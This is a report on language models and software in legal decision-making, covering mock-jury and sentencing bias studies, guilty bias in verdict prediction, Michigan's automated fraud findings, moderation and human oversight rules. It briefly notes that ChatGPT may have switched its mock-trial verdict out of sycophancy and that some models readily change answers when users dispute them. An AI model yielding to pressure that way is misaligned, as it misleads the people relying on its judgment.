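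The researchers also showed the models two versions of the case side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. In these comparisons, o1 showed no racial preference, although it had rated White defendants as guiltier in separate runs. It also chose the landscaper as more likely to be guilty than the dentist every time, whereas the models had leaned against the dentist in separate runs. An auditor who used only side-by-side comparisons would therefore have missed the racial bias and got the direction of the occupational bias wrong.

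Before giving a verdict, the models answered nine questions about matters such as credibility, memory and stereotypes. None of the questions were about what the defendant had intended or known, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models judge fault. The models assessed credibility only from written material, and each decided alone.

### Imitating particular jurors

Sun and colleagues gave their simulated jurors no personal characteristics. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tried to reproduce the answers of particular people. About 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service read about a robbery trial in which another defendant had confessed. The confession had four wordings, one that named the defendant and three that pointed to him less directly. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession increased their likelihood of finding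 him guilty. Three models from 2025 then answered as if they were each participant, based on that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

GPT-4.1's predictions differed from the real person's rating by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.36. People's ratings differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, which the researchers treat as the natural variation among jurors. A program that ignored the personal details and always answered with the group's average would also be off by 2.03 points. All three models did worse, even though they had five facts about each person.

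GPT-4.1's errors almost cancelled out, so it came close to the average juror but failed to predict individual jurors. Claude's ratings were 2.34 points too low on average, and a simple correction would probably remove part of its error.

In earlier trials, Harrington and Stillwell had let older models invent the jurors. One was a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ, and another was Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. Census data made the jurors more plausible, but the researchers noticed that the jurors still reasoned by stereotype. For example, a Latina nurse was more likely to mention discrimination, and a white veteran often stressed law and order.

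The researchers then trained an open model on the human answers and reported large gains in accuracy on one narrow task, rating how incriminating a confession is. Participants did not give a verdict on the whole case or an opinion about anyone's intent.

### A jury that deliberates

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes an October 2025 demonstration in which the case did depend on intent. Law students acted out a robbery trial while software converted their speech to text for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The 17-year-old defendant had stood behind the victim while another student demanded money. The prosecution had to prove that the defendant shared the robber's intent or had helped or encouraged him.

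ChatGPT first leaned towards conviction, Claude towards acquittal, and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three acquitted because the defendant's presence and size did not prove that he shared the intent. In the real case behind the exercise, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeal court had upheld the conviction.

The models' reasoning followed the law's distinction between frightening someone and intending to help rob him. But one mock trial can't show whether they or the judge reached the right result. ChatGPT may have changed its verdict because of a better argument or because of sycophancy. The models also had only words to work from. The prosecution relied partly on how the defendant had stood, stared and smiled, and a jury could have judged from his manner in the witness box whether his denial was credible.

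The models also seemed to have trouble applying the standard of proof. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that some gave an undecided answer with a confidence of about 0.55. If that number was the probability of guilt, the correct verdict was not guilty.

### When a model takes the accusation as fact

That mock trial included a defence lawyer, but models that predict verdicts from court documents often read only an account of the events written largely from the prosecution's point of view. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) call the resulting tendency to convict "guilty bias". They collected 3,412 South Korean trial judgments, including 2,121 acquittals, and counted how often models convicted people whom the courts had acquitted.

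Their method follows the three stages by which courts in South Korea, Germany and some other countries establish criminal liability:

1. *Offence*: whether the conduct meets the legal definition of the crime, including any state of mind it requires.
2. *Unlawfulness*: whether something justified the conduct, such as self-defence.
3. *Culpability*: whether the law can hold this person responsible, given their age, mental condition and circumstances.

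"Culpability" has a narrower meaning here than in the Model Penal Code, whose grades of fault mostly belong to the first stage. If the answer at any stage favours the defendant, the process ends in an acquittal.

At each stage, the same model first gives a provisional answer as judge, then argues against it as defence lawyer, citing the facts of the case. It then decides again as judge and may accept only the points that the facts support. At the first stage, the lawyer challenges the act, its causal link to the harm, or the intent. At the second, it looks for self-defence or necessity. At the third, it argues that the defendant was too young, mentally ill or under duress, or that nobody could have expected the defendant to obey the law in such a desperate situation.

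In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and slightly wounded the defendant. After someone took the knife away, the defendant knelt on the man's neck for about ten minutes until the police arrived, and the man died. The model first ruled that this went beyond self-defence. In the role of lawyer, it pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice. It then acquitted the defendant. The method worked because the written facts included the threats and the calls. Without them, the lawyer would have had much less to cite.

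The table gives results for three small open models released in 2024.

| Model | Wrongly convicted, without lawyer | With lawyer | Wrongly acquitted, without lawyer | With lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 30% | 1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 46% | 45% | 19% |

Adding the lawyer cut Qwen's rate of wrongful convictions from 73% to 13% among defendants whom courts had acquitted at the culpability stage. Qwen acquitted more people overall, but it also became better at telling the guilty from the innocent. Without the lawyer, it convicted 90% of the guilty and 84% of the innocent, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. With the lawyer, it convicted 69% of the guilty and 17% of the innocent. Llama also became better at telling the two groups apart, even though it convicted more innocent people.

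The benefit was smaller for two commercial models from 2025. Wrongful convictions fell from 77% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 60% to 58% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The method also makes Qwen acquit more guilty people. How many more depends on the share of defendants who are innocent. If 30 out of 1,000 were innocent, Qwen with the lawyer would wrongly convict about 5 of them instead of 25, but it would wrongly acquit about 304 guilty people instead of 97. About ten more guilty people would go free for each innocent person spared, which is the ratio in the old maxim that Jeong and Lee quote in favour of the presumption of innocence.

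Many of Qwen's 404 wrongful acquittals had nothing to do with fault. It made 370 of them at the first stage, and in about 68% of those, Qwen wrote that every element of the crime was satisfied and then answered "no". A simple check could catch such contradictions, though some correct acquittals may result from the same mistake. Qwen also often acquitted on the wrong ground, so it could reach a correct acquittal for the wrong reason. It scored only 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, for identifying the right stage.

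### Whether court records teach the bias

Jeong and Lee attribute the bias to training, because legal texts mostly present the prosecution's side and the standard datasets consist largely of convictions. Training may be part of the explanation, but their results suggest the prompt matters at least as much.

The three open models are general-purpose systems that the researchers did not train further on court records. Their original training data probably included some judgments, so training could still be a cause. But in another test, on Chinese cases, Qwen leaned the other way, toward acquittal, when simply asked for a verdict. It convicted 30% of the innocent and acquitted 70% of the guilty. With the same training, but a prompt that had it extract the elements of the crime and then work through the three stages, it convicted 53% of the innocent and acquitted only 4% of the guilty.

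A model may convict because the prompt presents an accusation as "the facts" and instructs it to rely on nothing else. The mock-jury experiment fits this explanation, since its models read both sides and a jury instruction, and they convicted less often than people did. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same model a one-sided and a neutral account of each case. To isolate the effect of training, they would need to compare two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained on court records.

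Adding acquittals to the training data is not enough to solve the problem. Another model was trained on artificial cases, in which a language model had rewritten the facts to make the defendant innocent. It did well on similar cases, but on the Korean judgments it convicted 83% of the innocent defendants and acquitted half of the guilty ones. It apparently learned to spot unnatural clues in the rewritten stories.

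### Sentences close to the judges' average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

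The consistency is useful, but the conclusion about accuracy does not follow. Suppose five judges sentence the same man to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average sentence is 6 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that answered "7 years" without reading the case would be off by only one year. If sentences follow a bell curve, judges differ from their average by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so any fixed answer within that distance will be closer to the average than the judges typically are.

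A model can beat the judges on this test and still be further from the correct sentence. In the same example, if the man was barely at fault and deserved 3 years, the judges are off by 3.4 years on average and the program is off by 4. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but wrongly argues that a model that beats the judges is closer to any plausible one.

Two cases about different crimes can't show whether a model gives longer sentences for greater fault. A better test would use several versions of one violent act, in which the defendant wanted the injury, knew it would happen or recklessly risked it. Researchers could then compare how much models and judges changed the sentence between versions, and a program that gave every version the same sentence would fail.

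*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also from Haifa, used real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. This is better evidence, since a model that gave the same sentence in every case would show no correlation. However, a model could achieve a strong correlation just by giving robbers longer sentences than shoplifters, even if its sentences didn't reflect differences in fault among robbers.

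### Traits that should not change a sentence

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) obtained much worse results in *LLMs on Trial*. They gave 16 models criminal cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese court documents and compared the models' sentences with the real ones. The average error was 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so some must have been far too long. The two studies used different cases and models, so neither shows how accurately models sentence in general.

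*LLMs on Trial* mainly tested whether facts that should not matter change the sentence. The researchers chose 65 traits of defendants, victims, court staff and proceedings, such as the defendant's wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They changed one trait at a time, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. They left out cases in which a trait could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case.

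Changing a trait altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, with the temperature at zero. Some of these changes were random, so Hu and colleagues looked for traits that consistently pushed sentences in one direction. Among 96 comparisons, chance alone would produce about five significant results at the usual 5% level. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at this temperature had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

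The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one. Models affected by the defendant's sex generally gave women lighter sentences, and those affected by household registration tended to give heavier sentences to people registered in rural areas. Earlier studies had found both patterns in human judges. By contrast, GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran simulated did not depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic, so a model that is unaffected by one irrelevant fact may still be affected by others.

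With about a thousand cases per trait, even a consistent difference of a few weeks could be statistically significant, so the number of biased traits doesn't measure how many extra months a poor defendant would serve. The level of the court had one of the strongest effects, but this may not reflect prejudice. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with longer sentences, though the effect is still unfair when the facts are identical.

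Newer and larger models were no fairer, and models that predicted real sentences more accurately showed more bias. If human judges punish some groups more harshly, a model can become more accurate by doing the same. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and answered without reasoning first. The one reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do noticeably better, but this is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

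These experiments show that something other than fault affects the models' sentences, but not how much weight the models give to fault, because no version changed what the defendant wanted or knew. Researchers could measure this with the same method by changing the description of the defendant's state of mind and comparing the effect with that of changing the judge's age.

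## Automated enforcement of laws that depend on intent or context

Public agencies used software to find violations and send out penalties long before anyone asked a language model to judge a case. They began with offences such as speeding, which don't require proof of fault. Serious problems followed when one American state used similar methods to find fraud, which depends on what a person knew and intended.

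### How traffic cameras avoid the question of fault

Speeding is a strict liability offence, so an enforcement program doesn't have to determine why a driver was going too fast. In principle, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, it only has to compare the car's speed with the limit. Radar can measure the speed, and the law sets the limit as a number.

A camera usually can't establish who was driving. The number plate in its picture identifies the vehicle's owner, who may have lent the car to somebody else. Legislatures dealt with this by making the owner liable. The New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply* lets New York City impose "monetary liability on the owner" when a driver exceeds the limit in a school speed zone. The owner pays a civil penalty but is not convicted.

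The same statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply*, also regulates the speed cameras, since they supply nearly all the evidence. Each camera must pass a self-test on each day of use and a calibration check every year, and the city must put up signs that warn drivers about the cameras.

Car owners can raise facts outside the picture through a short list of defences. In Florida, the owner of a car photographed running a red light gets notice of a $158 fine. News4JAX's *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026) reports that owners often have to name the driver or complete an affidavit to avoid paying. Courthouse News describes how this procedure went wrong for June Dhar, who was driving a rental car. The rental company named her as the driver, and Florida law then exposed her to a more expensive citation without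 first letting her pay the $158 fine. The state's highest court agreed that this had violated her rights to due process and equal protection.

In March 2026 a county judge in Florida called red-light camera cases "quasi-criminal" and held that the government must prove the driver's identity beyond reasonable doubt, according to WFTV. The judge wrote that the statute "impermissibly shifts the burden of proof to the accused", Mid Bay News reported. The order does not bind the rest of the state. But automated traffic enforcement relies on not having to identify the driver. If higher courts adopted the judge's reasoning, a picture of a number plate would no longer be enough, and the police would have to find out who was driving.

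### One speed limit, 52 programs

Turning a speed limit into code requires decisions that the law leaves open, even when there is no question of fault. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues demonstrated this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at Stanford in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the same speed data and limits to 52 programmers, who worked separately to write software that would issue tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

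Researchers quoted in Slashdot's *Speeding Ticket Robots* (2013) describe how a programmer could treat each speed reading above the limit as a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings as a single offence. If the sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends ten minutes slightly above the limit, the first program issues 600 tickets and the second issues one. A third program, which ignores anything less than 5 miles per hour over the limit, might issue none.

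The number of tickets also depended on the researchers' instructions, with programmers told to enforce the letter of the law issuing far more than those told to enforce its intent. None of this variation came from uncertainty about the facts or the driver's state of mind. A police officer also chooses how to apply the law at the roadside, usually without writing the choice down, and can choose differently for a driver rushing to hospital. Programmers have to choose in advance for everybody, and those in this experiment had no legal training.

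### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which Bridge Michigan (2024) describes as a $52 million computer. MiDAS went much further than a speed camera does, because its tasks included deciding whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits were guilty of fraud.

Fraud requires a guilty state of mind. Under the *Michigan Employment Security Act* (Michigan Legislature, 1936), a claimant commits fraud only by making a statement "knowing it to be false" or by hiding an important fact "knowingly and willfully with intent to defraud". A mistake on a form is not fraud, even if the claimant must repay the money.

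The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of December 2020 in a lawsuit by five claimants, sets out the process:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, online or by post.
3. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days (14 by post), or chose certain answers, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
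4. It issued notices that stated the finding, ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If these didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Agency staff could carry out most of these steps themselves, but they applied the same "logic trees", or fixed if-then rules, to decide whether there was fraud. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and noted that it was not programmed to determine whether a claimant had intentionally misled the agency. MiDAS could find fraud even when the claimant stated on the form that a false answer had been unintentional.

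The first step also produced false discrepancies. According to the claimants' complaint, summarised in the 2018 ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, MiDAS averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter and assigned the average to every week. If a waiter earned $3,900 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight, the average would be $300 a week, and the software would flag eight weeks of hidden wages. Other false flags probably came from missing data. Government Technology reports that claimants showed judges records that disproved the accusations. The agency had received those records but had not considered them when it made the fraud findings.

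The questionnaire could have corrected such errors, but it did not explain what the agency suspected or warn claimants that silence would count as fraud. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, which could ask about benefits from up to six years earlier and was sometimes sent to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. MiDAS treated an unopened message as conclusive proof of intent, whereas an English jury that draws a conclusion from a suspect's silence under questioning weighs it with the other evidence.

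This was partly deliberate. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to change a culture where staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. It suggested giving claimants fewer answers that would clear them, such as saying that an overpayment was due to a mistake. But CSG also recommended clearer wording and wanted an examiner to review the software's decisions. The agency adopted a form whose answers the software could easily process, but left out the clearer wording.

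### Three people the software accused

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he had intentionally misled it and owed $19,910, although he had been entitled to every payment he received. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). In September 2015 the agency finally looked at the information he had sent and declared its findings "null and void". It later returned the money.

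Kristen Mendyk's case is less clear-cut. She accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. The agency sent its questionnaires to her old address, then billed her $32,748, including $22,702 in penalties. According to the records, the software moved her case from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. She later admitted fraud in a settlement and agreed to pay $6,793.70. An admission made to settle a debt is weak evidence of what she was thinking when she filled in the form, but a person might have found out by asking her at the start.

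The third claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095. Her former employer said she had left her job voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible. She never answered the questionnaire and admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. This may have been careless, but it doesn't show that she had lied about her job two years earlier.

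### How often the fraud findings were wrong

In August 2017 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, then responsible for the state's unemployment insurance, published a review of the fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. The figures below, from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover the cases that nobody had appealed.

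| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, with referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the agency reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. It began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Earlier reports gave higher error rates for different sets of cases. In February 2016, the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals probably overstate the error rate, because people with a good defence are more likely to appeal. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the share of wrong findings at 93%, based on a partial review of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. The 85% figure is the best available for the software's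 own decisions, since the agency had by then reviewed every such case without an appeal.

Most of the reversals involved people who had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The software often identified a real overpayment but wrongly treated it as fraud. As with the invented benefit claims earlier, better data matching would not have prevented that mistake, though it would have helped the waiter with the averaged wages.

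### Warnings, settlements and a change in the law

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. According to the court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US Department of Labor warned her in September that an automated system was not allowed to decide whether somebody had committed fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that Michigan had broken federal rules.

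The U.S. Department of Labor explained its reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16*, sent to all the states in October 2015. When a claimant's account conflicts with other information, agency staff must make the finding because somebody has to judge the claimant's credibility and intent. The department still lists the letter as active.

Lawsuits brought claimants some relief, but it took years. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review its automated fraud findings. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of its constitution's due process guarantee. The ruling allowed Bauserman's lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether his allegations were true. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney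 General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

About 3,200 people shared that money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency says computer errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had been made to pay or had lost tax refunds without a chance to respond (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023).

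Claimants who sued individual officials did worse. In June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for two officials, Geskey and Moffett-Massey, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). The four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

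The legislature also amended the Michigan Employment Security Act, which now forbids a finding of fraud based "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was wilful or intentional. The usual penalty for a first fraud has fallen to the amount of the overpayment, so Cahoo's penalty would now be $7,095.

### The same words in different contexts

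Online moderation has a similar problem because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat, a joke between friends playing a board game, a line in a satirical sketch, or a quotation from a victim reporting the message. A slur can be an insult from one person and a term of solidarity from a member of the group it targets. A filter that searches for particular words treats all their uses the same way.

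In US criminal law, a threat differs from a victim's report of it partly in the speaker's mental state, or *mens rea*. The Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as threatening violence. A platform can write its own rule and remove a post without proving this, and a mistaken removal harms the user less than a conviction. But the platform still has to distinguish the victim's report from the threat.

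Language models can take a word's context into account, which a word filter can't, but some give it more weight than others. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all released in 2024, gave identical sentences markedly different scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's dedicated moderation service tended to treat slurs as hateful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the context.

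Quotation has also caused errors. Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found that the models of that time often failed to distinguish using hateful words from mentioning them, so they flagged posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors. Newer models probably do better on both tasks, since a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it contains most of the evidence a reader needs.

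More capable models can't resolve cases in which the evidence lies outside the post. A post may not show whether two people are friends, or whether its author belongs to the group a slur targets. A platform could give the model the whole conversation, the users' past messages and their personal details. That would improve some decisions, but the platform would have to examine far more of everyone's private life, and a person's identity still wouldn't prove what they meant.

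### Keeping the machine to the act

The simplest way to avoid MiDAS's central error is to let software detect acts and leave findings of fault to people. This requires more staff time. If an official had spent two hours on each of the 62,784 Michigan findings that nobody appealed, the work would have taken about 125,600 hours, or roughly 35 full-time staff for two years. That would have been expensive, but the state later paid $20 million to settle one lawsuit and had to review the cases anyway.

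Delay can also hurt the people a review is supposed to protect, because an honest claimant who waits months for a decision may be unable to pay the rent. During and after the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's agency accumulated about 800,000 open fraud investigations. In nearly 80% of them, it had not made the related payments by December 2022, according to a state audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Human review alone did not cause the backlog, since the pandemic brought an exceptional number of claims.

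An agency could save time by sending only uncertain cases to staff. This works if the software measures uncertainty about the legal question at issue. A payroll match might show with 99% certainty that a claimant received wages, but an agency that treated this as a clear case would skip the review even though nobody had considered intent. A language model's confidence is not a reliable guide either. Models gave nearly uniform answers to some questions about reasonableness on which people disagreed, so software that measures only the consistency of answers can classify a hard case as easy.

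### Asking before deciding

Federal guidance requires states to follow a different order from the one MiDAS followed. The U.S. Department of Labor later explained, in a set of answers, that when a wage record doesn't match a claim, the state must contact both the employer and the claimant before it establishes an overpayment. It must tell the claimant what the conflict is and let her reply. She may supply evidence that a log lacks, such as a letter from the employer or an explanation of why she thought casual wages didn't count.

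The drawback is that some wrong payments continue for longer. If the state can't decide in time whether a current recipient is still eligible, it must presume that they are and keep paying. Dishonest claimants also get a chance to prepare a false story, although if an official can check it, the story may itself become evidence of intent.

MiDAS technically sent people questions before it decided, so the design of those questions matters. A fair process would state the weeks and amounts in dispute, let people explain in their own words, and try another address if they didn't reply. A language model could sort the replies or draft follow-up questions, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether the replies are credible, since some models readily change their first answer when a user disputes it.

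### Changing the law to suit the machine

Legislators can also remove questions of intent or reasonableness, which are hard to automate, from the law. They might replace "drive at a reasonable speed" with a numerical limit, or make an offence one of strict liability, as they did for speeding. A benefits office could recover every overpayment without finding fault, perhaps with a small fixed charge, and accuse people of fraud only after an investigator has examined the case.

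Strict liability is tolerable for a traffic fine because the penalty is small and carries little stigma. Charging someone four times the overpayment for an honest mistake would be much harder to defend. Even a small charge penalizes blameless people, and it may hurt a poor claimant more than a car owner. Strict liability also discards information the public cares about, because a record of violations doesn't distinguish liars from people who misread a form.

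Casey and Niblett propose a more ambitious change in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They expect machines will be able to predict how a standard applies to a particular situation and instruct people before they act. They call such an instruction a *microdirective*. The legislature would state only a general aim, such as safe and efficient traffic. Software would then work out that a particular driver on a particular wet road should drive no faster than 38 miles per hour, and show that limit on the dashboard.

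A microdirective combines advantages of rules and standards that usually trade off in Kaplow's comparison. The driver gets an exact instruction, as with a rule, but one that reflects the fog and the empty road, as a standard would. A court would no longer have to decide afterwards whether 44 miles per hour had been reasonable.

Someone still has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety, and that decision would be hidden in the software rather than written in a statute that people can read. The system would also need constant data about where everyone is and what they are doing. An error in the prediction could send thousands of drivers too fast round the same bend. If the software issued a new instruction every few seconds, a driver could hardly challenge one before having to obey it.

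Microdirectives suit negligence much better than intent. A driver can obey a dashboard instruction to go no faster than 38 miles per hour while deliberately steering at a neighbour he hates. For offences like fraud, an instruction given in advance can at least improve the evidence. Suppose the benefits form tells a claimant that an employer has reported wages for that week and asks the claimant to check the entry. An honest claimant will often correct the mistake, so there is nothing to punish. If another claimant reads the message and enters zero anyway, an official has better grounds for inferring that the claimant knew the entry was false, though the employer's report may still be wrong.

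### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most of these designs rely on a person to catch the software's errors. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator had been involved, compared with 85% of those made by software alone. Investigators may have prevented some errors, but they may also have received stronger cases, and the figures can't separate the two explanations. Either way, investigators did not prevent thousands of unsupported accusations.

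The agency's procedures gave reviewers little reason to disagree with the software. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software, so they would reach the same result from an unanswered questionnaire. The claimants alleged that the employees who oversaw MiDAS after August 2015 exercised no more discretion than the software had. Under the consultants' plan for human review, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject the software's recommendation but not to accept it.

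Research outside Michigan also casts doubt on human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He warned that a nominal reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate and take the blame for its mistakes.

Reviewers don't always defer to machines, however. In two Dutch experiments with about 1,500 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about the person concerned. A reviewer who overrules the software selectively can therefore add bias to its errors.

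An agency can test its reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. The test should include cases in which the act is certain and only the intent is missing, because those made up most of Michigan's reversals. Reviewers also need the claimant's explanation, enough time to read it, and the power to reject a finding without asking permission.

### European limits on automated decisions

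Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

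Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to evade it by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities have said that a token review does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it.

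The GDPR does not cover the police when they investigate or prosecute crimes. A separate 2016 directive does, and its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position unless the law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Unlike the US Department of Labor's letter, neither text makes intent a special case, so a member state could authorise automated fraud findings if its safeguards were good enough.

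Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. Police therefore may not treat a man as a likely burglar merely because software has combined his age, address and debts. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

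The Act classes other uses as "high-risk" and sets requirements for their accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These uses include software that evaluates the reliability of evidence for the police and software that helps authorities grant, withdraw or reclaim essential public benefits. The oversight provisions mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

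If a system like MiDAS were used in the EU, it would probably fall outside the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, because it would start from a discrepancy in a person's records rather than a prediction about their character. It might not even count as AI under the Act, whose definition is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would be the greater obstacle, since a fraud finding issued with no human involvement is a solely automated decision with legal effects.

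## Whether an AI system should decide cases as a judge

When an agency's software wrongly accuses someone, that person can usually turn to a court. If the court also relies on software, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. How much this matters depends on which of four jobs the court's software does.

A *research aid* finds statutes, earlier cases and passages in the file. A *drafter* writes up a decision the judge has already made. An *adviser* proposes a result, which the judge may reject. A *decision-maker* issues a ruling that binds the parties unless a higher court overturns it. At the end of 2026, research aids are common in courts, while judges report using drafters and advisers much less. Officially, people still make the decisions in the United States, China, India and the EU. Estonia was not building a "robot judge" for small claims, despite a widely repeated story from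 2019, as its justice ministry said in 2022.

### What judges say they use it for

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 62% of the respondents had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Some of the uses they reported correspond to the four roles.

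| Role | Closest answer in the survey | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Research aid | Conduct legal research | 30.0% |
| Drafter | Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Adviser | Inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Decision-maker | Make decisions | 1.8% |

The 1.8% who used AI to make decisions were two judges out of 110. They may have meant decisions about scheduling, since the survey had no question about the type of decision. Even if the judges who replied were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2% and 6%. The answers are also a little unreliable, because fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools and then said they didn't use AI in their work.

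Judges may know even less about how their staff use AI. About 40% of judges in the survey said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and some didn't know whether their staff used it. A quarter had no official policy on AI. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, each withdrew an order full of errors. An intern had used ChatGPT on one, and a law clerk had used Perplexity on the other. One judge in the survey said that a clerk had asked an AI tool for a legal memo as an experiment, and that ten of the eleven cases cited in the memo did not exist.

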